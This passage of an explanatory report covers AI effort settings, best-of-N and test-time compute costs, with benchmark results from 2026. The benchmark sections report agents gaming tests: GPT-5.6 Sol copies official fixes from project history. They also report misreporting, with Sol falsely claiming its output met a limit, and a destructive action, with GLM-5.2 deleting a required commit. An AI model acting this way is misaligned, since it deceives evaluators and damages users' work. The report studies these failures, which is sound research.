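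They then tested a simpler agent on the nine solved problems, with 100 independent attempts at each. Every attempt was a long session in which the model revised its proof in response to Lean's error messages, so the method combined sequential work with parallel repetition. The agent solved all nine. As expected, when they grouped the attempts into batches of up to ten, larger batches succeeded more often, but each extra attempt added less. On two of the problems, a more elaborate agent that shared partial proofs between its workers cost between a fifth and a half as much as the simple one. The simple agent failed on all nine when it ran on smaller models.

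In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom recorded failures as well as successes from the start. Bloom picked 68 of the most interesting conjectures still open in August 2026, and five models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two, at about $10,000 per success once its failed attempts are included, and the other four models settled none. That may well be cheap, since either solution would have merited a paper in a leading journal if a human had found it.

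The two researchers then spent more on GPT-6 Astra, less systematically and often with larger budgets per attempt. Over $220,000 in total brought the number of settled conjectures to five:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47–$271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154–$249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

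All 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures failed. If each of those attempts had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 1.7%, and a solution would cost over $17,000 even at $300 an attempt. Repetition helped with the three conjectures that the model solved on only some attempts, where one failure didn't mean the next attempt would fail. It was unnecessary for the two that the model solved every time, and most of the money seems to have gone to the ones it never solved.

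Better models or methods may have been a better use of resources than more attempts. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the benchmark, listed solutions to 17 of the 68 conjectures. Many of these solutions came from a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month.

The largest known case is OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents that worked in parallel, exchanged messages and reached a solution after 88 hours. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, and writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The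 model was unreleased and had no public price, but at GPT-6 Astra's rates, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, and the software developer Simon Willison puts the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried at $15 million.

OpenAI first put groups of agents on every open Millennium Prize problem and on some easier ones. When about 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result to build on. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the $1 million prize, so the spending was worthwhile only if the proof, or the demonstration of what the model could do, was worth several times that amount.

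## What does an effort setting control, and how does best-of-N come into it?

Few users of a commercial model write a program that draws N answers and ranks them. They usually get an *effort setting*, a choice of named levels that changes how much work the model puts into one response. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe their levels as controls on how deeply the model works, and none of them documents a level that sets N. Companies offer parallel attempts in separate modes, and have reported test scores that used best-of-N.

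### The levels at three companies

Anthropic offers five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Its developer documentation, *Effort*, defines the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still reasons about difficult problems, but less than at higher levels.

The setting also affects tool calls, the commands a model uses to do things like run a search or edit a file. At low effort, Claude tends to combine several operations into one call, start without announcing a plan and report briefly afterwards. At high effort, it may make more calls, explain its plan first and comment its code more fully. Effort can therefore change what information a model finds as well as how long it reasons. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model, is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort when it works as an agent with a long prompt.

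The effort setting barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's visible replies, so Anthropic advises users who want a shorter answer to ask for one in the prompt.

The same level name can mean different amounts of work on different models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasons a different amount at a given level than Sonnet 5 did, and Anthropic recommends testing the levels again after changing models. The default level is high on most Claude models but medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so a program that never set the level dropped from high to medium when it was switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

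OpenAI's effort scale has up to seven values, from "none" and "minimal" to "xhigh" and "max", and each model accepts only some of them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists five for GPT-6.1 Sol, from "low" to "max", with "medium" as the default. GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept "none", so its users can't switch reasoning off. At the same level, the models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. According to OpenAI, they may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a problem. Users can't read these tokens but pay for them as output.

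Google calls its control a thinking level and lists low, medium and high for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with medium as the default. Some other Gemini 3 models also accept minimal, which doesn't guarantee that the model skips reasoning. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes the levels as relative guidelines rather than strict token guarantees, which is almost the same as Anthropic's definition. In October 2026, Google replaced the Extended Thinking option in its consumer app with low, medium and high levels, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026).

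Choosing a model can amount to choosing an effort level. Real Python's *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained* describes Carbon, which Google released in November 2026, as its sibling Argon "with more thinking". The two models have the same tools, context window and price per token, and users can adjust Carbon further with a thinking level. Carbon costs more because it uses more tokens. At the $20 per million output tokens that Google scheduled for December, 30,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer would cost 61 cents, including one cent for the answer.

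### Limits that cut the work off

An effort level influences when the model stops on its own, whereas a hard token limit cuts it off even if it hasn't finished. Developers can set a limit for both Claude and GPT models, and it covers the reasoning and the reply together. If a GPT model reaches the limit while it is still reasoning, the user pays for the reasoning and may receive no answer. OpenAI therefore recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first, and Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for Claude Opus 5 at its top two effort levels. Raising the effort level without raising the limit can result in fewer answers.

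A gentler kind of limit ends only the reasoning and lets the model answer from the reasoning it has done so far. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka's review of how developers build these settings, describes two open models that support this. With Qwen3, the software stops the reasoning at the chosen number of tokens and inserts an instruction to answer. Qwen3's developers reported that they had not trained it to do this and that the ability emerged from other training. NVIDIA did train Nemotron 3 Ultra to answer from unfinished reasoning. Its researchers cut complete reasoning records at random lengths, attached the original final answers and trained the model on the result.

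A token budget isn't always a hard limit, though. Google lets users set a thinking budget for its older Gemini 2.5 models, from 128 to 32,768 tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model may use more or fewer tokens than the budget, so the budget is an effort setting expressed as a number.

Another weakness of an absolute token budget is that users must know in advance how difficult a question is to choose the budget well. *e1* (Kleinman, Trager and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this problem. A budget of 2,000 tokens is generous for a simple sum and far too small for an olympiad problem. A level such as "low" lets the model adjust the amount to the question.

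### How a model learns what "low" means

An effort level usually appears in the model's prompt as words or a number. For example, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models receive a line that gives the reasoning effort as low, medium or high. The line works as intended only if the model has learned during training how much to reason for each label.

One way to teach this is reinforcement learning with a charge for every token. The developer puts an effort label in the prompt, the model writes several answers, and a program rewards each one:

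reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − λ(e) × number of tokens

Here e is the effort level and λ(e) is the charge per token, which is high for low effort and low for high effort.

Suppose a model can answer a question in 2,000 tokens with a 70% chance of being right, or in 10,000 tokens with a 90% chance. The table shows the average reward for each approach under two made-up token penalties.

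| Effort label and charge | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 0.05 per 1,000 tokens | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| High, 0.01 per 1,000 tokens | 0.68 | 0.80 |

After enough such questions, the model learns to reason briefly when it sees "low" and at length when it sees "high".

The reward has the same form as the rule for buying extra samples, where a user weighs the value of a right answer against its cost. At $10 per million tokens, 1,000 tokens cost one cent. A charge of 0.01 therefore suits someone who values a right answer at $1, and a charge of 0.05 suits someone who values it at 20 cents. On this reading, an effort label corresponds roughly to how much a right answer is worth, but the developer fixed the charge during training, and the user doesn't know what it is.

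Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, is the clearest published case of this approach. Its effort setting is a number between 0 and 1 in the system message, and during reinforcement learning the developers adjusted the penalty per token to match that number. The formula above is Raschka's reconstruction, and the company has not published the exact reward or the size of the penalties.

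A fixed charge works badly on hard questions. If a problem needs 30,000 tokens, the low-effort charge in the example comes to 1.5, which is more than a right answer earns, so the model does better by giving up at once. Kleinman and colleagues avoid this with a limit that depends on the question. They add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Let's spend 40% effort", and draw 16 answers. An answer earns a reward only if it is right and satisfies

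length < r × 2.5 × average length of the right answers

where r is the requested effort as a fraction, from 0.2 to 1. If the right answers to a question average 4,000 tokens, the limit is 2,000 tokens at 20% effort, 4,000 at 40% and 10,000 at full effort. If no answer is right, there is no limit, so the model is free to keep exploring. As the model finds shorter solutions, the average falls and the limit tightens with it.

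Kleinman and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, the requested percentage did not affect the length of the answers, so the models had to learn what it meant. Later, a higher percentage produced longer reasoning, even on law-school admission questions and other subjects outside mathematics. At full effort, one small model spent only about 20% of its tokens on the easier half of the problems.

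Other developers train a separate model for each level and then combine them. DeepSeek V4 has three modes: no reasoning, high and max. Each came from a specialist model with its own length penalty and context window. Of the two specialists that reason, the max one had the smaller penalty and the longer window. DeepSeek then trained one final model to reproduce the specialists' behaviour, which is called distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 combines nine specialists, one for each pairing of three effort levels with three kinds of task. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a right answer earned +1 and a wrong one 0, but any answer over the token budget, right or wrong, earned −1.

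Developers can also use examples to train a model to follow an effort setting. NVIDIA first trained Nemotron 3 Ultra for its medium level on answers that gpt-oss had written at medium effort, then refined the behaviour with reinforcement learning.

Training a model to be brief can make it less able to benefit from longer reasoning. When Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an earlier model, it found that a fixed budget could make a model rely too heavily on short solutions. It alternated between training with and without a budget, which cut the number of tokens by 25% to 30% with little change in test scores. This method doesn't give users a setting to adjust, but the problem matters for models that have one, because a max level is of little use if the model can no longer benefit from long reasoning.

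OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how they train the effort levels of their commercial models. Raschka suspects that OpenAI combines reinforcement learning with training on examples, and that choosing a level simply changes the prompt. The companies' advice on caching supports the second part of that guess. Caching lets a provider reuse its processing of the start of a prompt if that start hasn't changed. Anthropic warns that changing the effort level between requests can make the cache useless, because the level affects the prompt. OpenAI likewise advises developers to leave the level in the request unchanged and to send any new level as a later item. Both companies therefore seem to put the level into the model's input, but this doesn't show what their models were rewarded for during training.

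### Selecting, merging and dividing

An effort level mainly changes sequential compute, so a user can combine it with best-of-N and draw N low-effort or N high-effort answers.

A system that runs several agents or attempts at once isn't always using best-of-N. Suppose someone wants a report on the economies of four countries. With *selection*, which is best-of-N, the system writes four complete reports and returns the best one unchanged. With *merging*, it writes four complete reports and combines their contents into a new one. With *division of labour*, four agents cover one country each, and the system joins the parts.

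The mathematics of best-of-N, where accuracy can't exceed pass@N, applies only when the system selects one of its attempts. Merging attempts can produce a right answer even when all of them are wrong, if one has the correct method and another the correct data. It can also introduce a mistake into a right answer.

If four agents each write one part of a report and get it right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole report is right only 66% of the time. One agent that did all four parts equally well would have the same success rate, so dividing the work saves time without making the result more accurate. Four independent attempts at the entire report, each with a 66% chance of being right, would include a right one 98.6% of the time, but they take four times as much computation and need a verifier to find it.

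The clearest example of selection is in the scores Anthropic announced with Claude 4 in May 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software issues used in several of the experiments above, Claude Opus 4 solved 72.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7% in ordinary use. Anthropic also reported "high compute" results of 79.4% and 80.2%. To get these, it ran several attempts at each issue in parallel, discarded any patch that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This is best-of-N with two verifiers, an ordinary program followed by a learned model. Anthropic didn't state the number of attempts or describe how it had trained the scoring model. It used this procedure to run the test, and none of the five effort levels it now offers reproduces it.

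Google's Deep Think, a separate mode for subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, seems closer to merging. 9to5Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think rolling out now for Google AI Ultra* (2025) reported Google's explanation that Gemini generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before settling on an answer. Doshi (2025) wrote only, in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, that the next version explores several hypotheses at once, which could describe selection, merging or a mixture. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, which announced a later upgrade, presented the mode as a tool for research problems that often lack a single correct solution. Merging still makes sense for such problems, but a majority vote would be of little use.

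Published results often compare modes like this with ordinary effort levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports that the February 2026 version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 at max effort and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at high effort. Parallel reasoning may not account for all of the 53.5-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro, because the underlying model may also have improved.

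OpenAI's *pro mode*, available with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, is harder to classify. It does more work on a request than the standard mode and returns a single final answer, but takes longer. OpenAI doesn't explain in its developer documentation whether the extra work consists of parallel attempts, further revision or something else. Developers choose the mode and the effort level independently, so a request can use pro mode at low effort or standard mode at max. OpenAI bills all the work behind the final answer at the chosen model's standard token rates.

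OpenAI gives more detail about its multi-agent feature, in which one copy of the model coordinates several subagents working in parallel, then combines their results. The company introduced the feature as a beta with GPT-5.6 and recommends it for tasks that split cleanly into independent parts. This is division of labour, as was much of the work of the 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. Division of labour isn't always separate from verification. Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, reports that Google is previewing teams of agents that divide up a project and also check one another's work.

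For the top two effort levels of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic advises users to leave enough tokens for the model to act "across subagents and tool calls". A high effort level may therefore lead an agent to divide its work among subagents, which is different from repeating the whole task N times.

| Control | What it changes | Do attempts run in parallel? | Billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic effort, low to max | Amount of reasoning and tool use | None documented | By tokens used |
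| OpenAI reasoning effort, none to max | Amount of reasoning | None documented | Reasoning tokens count as output |
| Google thinking level, minimal to high | Depth of reasoning | None documented | Reasoning tokens plus answer tokens |
| Hard output limit | Where the output stops | No | Tokens produced before the cut |
| OpenAI pro mode | Total work behind one final answer | Not disclosed | All tokens, at the model's standard rates |
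| OpenAI multi-agent | Number of agents sharing a task | Subagents run in parallel on parts of it | Probably the tokens of all agents |
| Google Deep Think in the Gemini app | Number of ideas explored before answering | Yes, in Google's description | AI Ultra subscription |
| Best-of-N built by the user | Number of complete attempts | Yes | N answers plus the checks |

In November 2026, the AI Ultra subscription cost $99.99 or $199.99 a month in the United States, depending on the usage limits. Subscribers pay nothing extra for another Deep Think query until they reach their limit, while people who pay by the token are billed for any extra work.

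### What users can't see

The companies don't publish how many tokens a given level will use, and they couldn't promise an exact number, because the models adapt to the question. They could publish typical ranges for common tasks. If Deep Think or pro mode runs several lines of reasoning, the companies don't disclose how many, or what chooses or combines them. A bill shows how many tokens pro mode used, but not whether they went to many short attempts or one long one.

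A user who doesn't know N or the verifier's error rates can't estimate the maximum accuracy of such a mode. They also can't tell whether an error occurred because the generator never produced the right answer or because the verifier didn't select it. They can only measure the final accuracy on questions with known answers.

Anyone can still run best-of-N with a known N by sending the same request N times at any effort level and scoring the results with a verifier of their choice. But developers can't always use some of the techniques described above with commercial models. When a GPT-6 model reasons before answering, OpenAI doesn't let developers set the temperature, so they can't tune it to the number of samples. They also can't get the model's token probabilities, which Kwok and colleagues used to turn coarse marks into finer scores. Using that method with a GPT-6 judge would require setting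 effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra doesn't support.

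## Does a higher effort setting give better answers?

Raising the effort from low to high usually produces more right answers on hard problems with a definite answer. Above high, the gains are often too small to distinguish from chance, and on some kinds of task more effort helps little or not at all. Most experiments varied only the effort level, so they tested sequential compute, not best-of-N.

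The most detailed comparison is *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* by Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026). They ran eight models on four benchmarks and changed only the effort level. The models answered in a single response on AIME 2026 (30 problems, each run ten times per level) and GPQA Diamond (198 science questions, each run four times per level). The models worked as agents over many steps on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) and 44 software issues from SWE-Bench Pro. The budget allowed only one run of each agent task per level and no max-effort runs for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so their top level was xhigh.

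The table gives the percentage of correct answers at low effort and at the highest effort tested, for five of the eight models. The SWE-Bench Pro column uses a version of the benchmark that the researchers had stripped of the published fixes.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 → 96.7 | 81.8 → 90.0 | 49.4 → 70.8 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
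| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7 → 97.0 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 65.2 → 74.2 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7 → 99.7 | 91.0 → 93.1 | 76.4 → 82.0 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3 → 97.3 | 78.8 → 90.0 | 57.3 → 75.3 | 56.8 → 50.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7 → 90.7 | 84.2 → 94.3 | 77.5 → 73.0 | 54.5 → 70.5 |

Accuracy rose from the lowest reasoning level to the highest for seven of the eight models on AIME, six on Terminal-Bench and five on SWE-Bench Pro. Sol gained little on AIME because it was already nearly perfect at low effort. The SWE-Bench Pro figures are rough, since each task is worth 2.3 points and Sonnet's drop was three tasks.

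### Tasks that were solved at low effort and lost at high

A model can fail questions at a higher effort setting that it solved at a lower one, even when its total score rises. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on GPQA, it solved 16 more questions overall but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low. On Terminal-Bench, every model lost some tasks between its lowest and highest levels. GPT-5.6 Sol gained five tasks and lost eight when it went from high to xhigh, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89.

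This doesn't show that xhigh is worse than high. A model that solves a task 70% of the time at both levels will pass at high and fail at xhigh in 21% of comparisons. If the two levels were equally good for Sol, chance alone would split the 13 tasks whose result changed eight to five, or more unevenly, over half the time.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge the problem and checked it on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four published runs per task at each level. A task counted as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Losses still appeared between every pair of neighbouring levels, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 90 solved tasks at high to 85 at xhigh. Four runs don't eliminate the effect of chance, because a task with a 40% success rate at both levels would still count as lost about 11% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that reversals occurred at rates comparable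 to chance, and they don't claim that higher effort makes any particular task harder. Still, someone who runs a task once has no guarantee that a higher level will reach a result that a lower one would have reached.

### The price of effort on tasks that don't need it

Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model had solved at every effort level, to separate wasted spending from useful spending. On these tasks, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, but most increases were much smaller. On Terminal-Bench, the average cost rose 2.5-fold from low to xhigh for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0-fold for Claude Sonnet 5.

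Longer reasoning accounts for only part of the increase in cost. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, while its number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Each call sends the session so far back to the model, so the input cost rose from $0.17 to $0.60. On DeepSWE, input made up 69% to 91% of the cost, and reasoning made up at most 15%.

For the same reason, turning reasoning off can raise the cost. On one set of agent tasks that were always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

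Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), however, says that higher effort "generally won't artificially inflate usage for simple tasks". Sonnet 5's threefold increase seems inconsistent with this, although a terminal task that a model can solve at low effort isn't necessarily simple. The older gpt-oss models fit the description better. Hu and Wang (2026) found in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that these models reasoned for about as long at low effort as at high on basic arithmetic, and concluded that the setting acts as an upper limit that easy questions don't reach.

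Higher effort can even be cheaper. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on a set of interactive puzzles. With the standard software for connecting a model to the puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort for $38,166 and 62.7% at max effort for $26,098. Better planning probably saved actions, each of which costs money. With different software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, every effort level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so preserving the reasoning mattered far more than the effort level.

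### More checking and more looking up

Higher effort also changes what an agent does. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks came with each software project's full history, which could include the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. In one case, with reasoning switched off, Sol repaired the code itself in 15 calls for $0.19. At xhigh, it made the same repair, then found the official fix, replaced its own file with it, and submitted that version, in 27 calls for $1.00.

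Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Sol's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, and all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower at their top effort level. Sol's rate at low effort fell only from 61.4% to 59.1%, so raising effort from low to xhigh, which had seemed to add 16 points, now added nothing. Published scores that rise with effort may therefore partly measure how hard a model searches for the answer key.

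The other large change was more self-checking. The researchers had a language model label the steps in a sample of the agents' records. The average number of checks rose even on terminal tasks where Claude Sonnet 5 got the same result at its lowest and highest levels. It rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks the model passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

Self-checks can also miss errors. On one task, Sol at its highest effort level reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the external test showed that it didn't. The low-effort run passed. On another task, GLM-5.2 at max effort checked its work more than it had at the lower level, but it rewrote the project's history and deleted a commit (a saved change) that the tests required.

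### Escalation

Low effort is enough for many tasks, so an obvious policy is to start there and pay for more only when it fails. Sun and colleagues tested the simplest version of this *escalation* by calculating its results from runs they already had. The model first tries at its lowest reasoning level. If an external check rejects the result, the model starts over at its highest level, and the user pays for both attempts.

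Compared with always using the top effort level, escalation cut the median model's cost by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it raised the success rate of all eight models but lowered the cost of only four. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 76.1% to 83.0% while its cost fell by 8.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost rose the most, by 88.3%.

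A short calculation gives the condition for a saving. Let c_L and c_H be the costs of a low-effort and a high-effort attempt, and p_L the chance that the low-effort attempt passes. If all tasks cost about the same, then

cost of escalation = c_L + (1 − p_L) × c_H

This is less than c_H whenever c_L is less than p_L × c_H. For Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench, low effort cost about a third as much as xhigh on the always-solved tasks and succeeded 57% of the time, which predicts a saving of about 24%. The actual saving was smaller, probably because the tasks that fail at low effort also cost the most at xhigh.

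The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, partly because escalation gets two tries where the fixed setting gets one. Escalation keeps every low-effort success and adds every high-effort success on the remaining tasks, so in this calculation it can't do worse than a single high-effort attempt. The researchers made a fairer comparison on DeepSWE, between escalation and two tries at the same effort level. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per task, and the second attempt takes place only if the first fails.

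| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

Two attempts at xhigh solved the most tasks for every model, but whether they are worth it depends on the price of the extra successes. For Sol, raising the second attempt from low effort to xhigh costs about $12 per additional task solved, and then raising the first as well costs about $73 per additional task. For Luna, raising the first attempt after the second costs only 87 cents per additional task. Luna almost never solves these tasks at low effort, so there is little point in trying low effort first.

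### Counting the user's time

An API bill leaves out the time that someone spends waiting. Sun and colleagues added it as

full cost = API bill + hourly wage × output tokens / (3,600 × tokens per second)

with the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol always solved, this raised the average cost at xhigh from $1.24 to $4.62. On Terminal-Bench, it raised the saving from escalation from 17.4% to 26.3% for Sol and from 8.7% to 18.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, and it turned Luna's 8.2% extra cost into a 5.1% saving. Kimi K3's saving shrank from 30.5% to 19.6%, and three models still cost more with escalation than without it.

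The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while the model writes, so it overstates the time lost by anyone who does other work in the meantime. It also leaves out the time that tools take to run, so it understates the wait when the model uses them.

### The check has to be reliable

All these results assume a check that never makes a mistake. A learned verifier sometimes accepts a wrong low-effort answer, and the program then never tries high effort. Suppose low effort is right 60% of the time and high effort 80%, the two attempts are independent, and the program returns the second answer unchecked. With a perfect check, escalation is right 92% of the time. With the strict verifier from the earlier examples, which accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, it is right 88% of the time. With the lenient verifier, which accepts 93.1% and 50.7%, it is right 75% of the time,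 which is worse than the 80% from using high effort for everything.

Without a check, the model could try to judge in advance how much effort a task needs. Sun and colleagues gave the models each task description and asked for the lowest effort level that would be enough. The models' choices had no consistent advantage over random ones. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, for example, Kimi K3's choices led to the same success rate as random ones, 79.5%, and saved 3.1% of the cost. A task description often doesn't reveal what makes the task hard, while a failed attempt at least shows that low effort wasn't enough that time.

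### Physics, teamwork and web research

On other kinds of task, the effect of effort depends heavily on the model. In *CaveBench*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models a series of images from inside a physical apparatus and asked which controls someone had operated outside it. An answer counted only if all six steps were right. On 200 such questions, going from low to high effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The effect on Sol also varied by apparatus. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on a test of stress patterns in transparent material, though each had only ten questions.

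The gains were steadier but small in a test of how well models work in a team. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) used 240 tasks in which a scripted teammate causes a problem. Going from the default level to high raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7, at 1.0 to 4.8 times the cost. At high effort, models gave in more easily in negotiations but took the initiative more often, except for Kimi, whose initiative score fell by 25.7 points. Kimi wrote more but used fewer tools, so it read less of the shared workspace and missed the problems there.

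Web research may benefit least from higher effort. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* reports scores on more than 150 research tasks. From low effort to high, GPT-5's score fell from 49.6% to 48.1%, Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 49.9% to 47.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 55%. Only Claude Opus 4.6 improved, from 53.1% to 55.0%, at 2.3 times the cost. FutureSearch argues that such tasks depend on finding information, and that more deliberation leads a model to doubt good early findings. Differences of one or two points on a test of this size could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that high effort cost more and made little difference. These models are also well behind current ones.

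### Where the gains level off

Developers have begun to publish scores across a range of effort settings instead of a single score. According to claudefa.st, Anthropic's charts for Claude Fable 5.1 plot score against cost per task, with a line for each model from low effort to max. Outside testers publish similar figures. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives results on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

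| Effort level | Index score | Output tokens, whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Going from low to medium effort added nine points and about eight million tokens. Going from high to max added two points and 29 million tokens, and more than doubled the time.

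Claude models level off at about the same place. On an earlier version of the index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65 at xhigh for $2.72 per task and 66 at max for $3.76, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If one point meant one more right answer per 100 tasks, each extra right answer at max would cost $104. On a later version, Artificial Analysis lists scores of 43 at medium, 47 at high, 50 at xhigh and 49 at max. The Decoder reports that in a programming test by Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 rose from 76.7% at low to 89.8% at high, then fell to slightly over 88% at both higher levels. Max effort can still help a little on hard puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 97.5% at both high and max on ARC-AGI-1, but 88.3% at high and 90.4% at max on the more difficult ARC-AGI-2.

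### Which tasks repay more effort

A higher effort setting seldom improves routine work. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) had two GPT-5.6 models code invoices, process refunds and do 12 other office jobs over 840 runs. The models completed the work correctly at both low and max effort, and low effort took about 43% fewer output tokens and 20% less time. A test like this can't show a benefit from higher effort, because low effort leaves nothing to improve. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) makes the same point about two software tasks on which Claude Opus 5 got identical scores at all five effort levels. Still, someone whose work is that easy for the model has no reason to pay for higher effort.

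More reasoning also helps little when the model lacks the information it needs. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 questions that require close inspection of an image. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to xhigh increased the cost nearly a hundredfold but accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Accuracy stayed low because the model still failed to pick out the relevant details.

A higher effort setting helps most when a model would otherwise stop too soon. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo et al., 2026) gave agents 25 minutes to repair neural networks with deliberately damaged weights. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered 12% of the lost performance at low effort and 24% at xhigh, probably because it worked for about twice as long before stopping. The other six models showed no consistent benefit, though nine problems with usually two attempts at each are too few to rule out a modest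 one. Most of these models already worked until time ran out. Extending the limit to two hours raised Gemini 4 Neon's recovery from 25% to 83%, a far larger gain than any change of effort level produced.

Anthropic advises users to raise the effort if Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and to choose a more capable model if Claude had all the information, clearly tried and still failed. Sun and colleagues' results support the advice about choosing a more capable model. GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort matched the smaller Luna at xhigh on AIME and beat it on the other three benchmarks.

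## Should users set the effort themselves?

A higher effort level is worth the money on only some tasks, so someone has to decide when to use it. Users know what they need an answer for but usually can't tell how much work it will take. Providers can measure how their models perform at each level, but they don't know how serious a mistake would be for a particular user. Providers that charge by the token also earn more from longer answers.

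### What only the user knows

A student writing a quiz and a nurse preparing an injection can use the same words to ask about two medicines. A wrong answer would matter little to the student but could harm the nurse's patient. Software that receives only the question can't determine which of them asked it.

The gain from choosing high effort over low is

gain = (a_H − a_L) × (V + L) − extra token cost − cost of the extra wait

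Here a_H and a_L are the model's accuracy at high and low effort, V is the value of a right answer, and L is the loss from acting on a wrong one. Each additional right answer adds V and avoids L.

The invented model used earlier is right 70% of the time after 2,000 tokens and 90% after 10,000. At $10 per million tokens, high effort costs eight cents more. At 100 tokens per second, it also takes 80 seconds longer, which is worth about 75 cents at the average US wage.

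| User | Right answer earns | Wrong answer costs | Extra wait costs | Gain from high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
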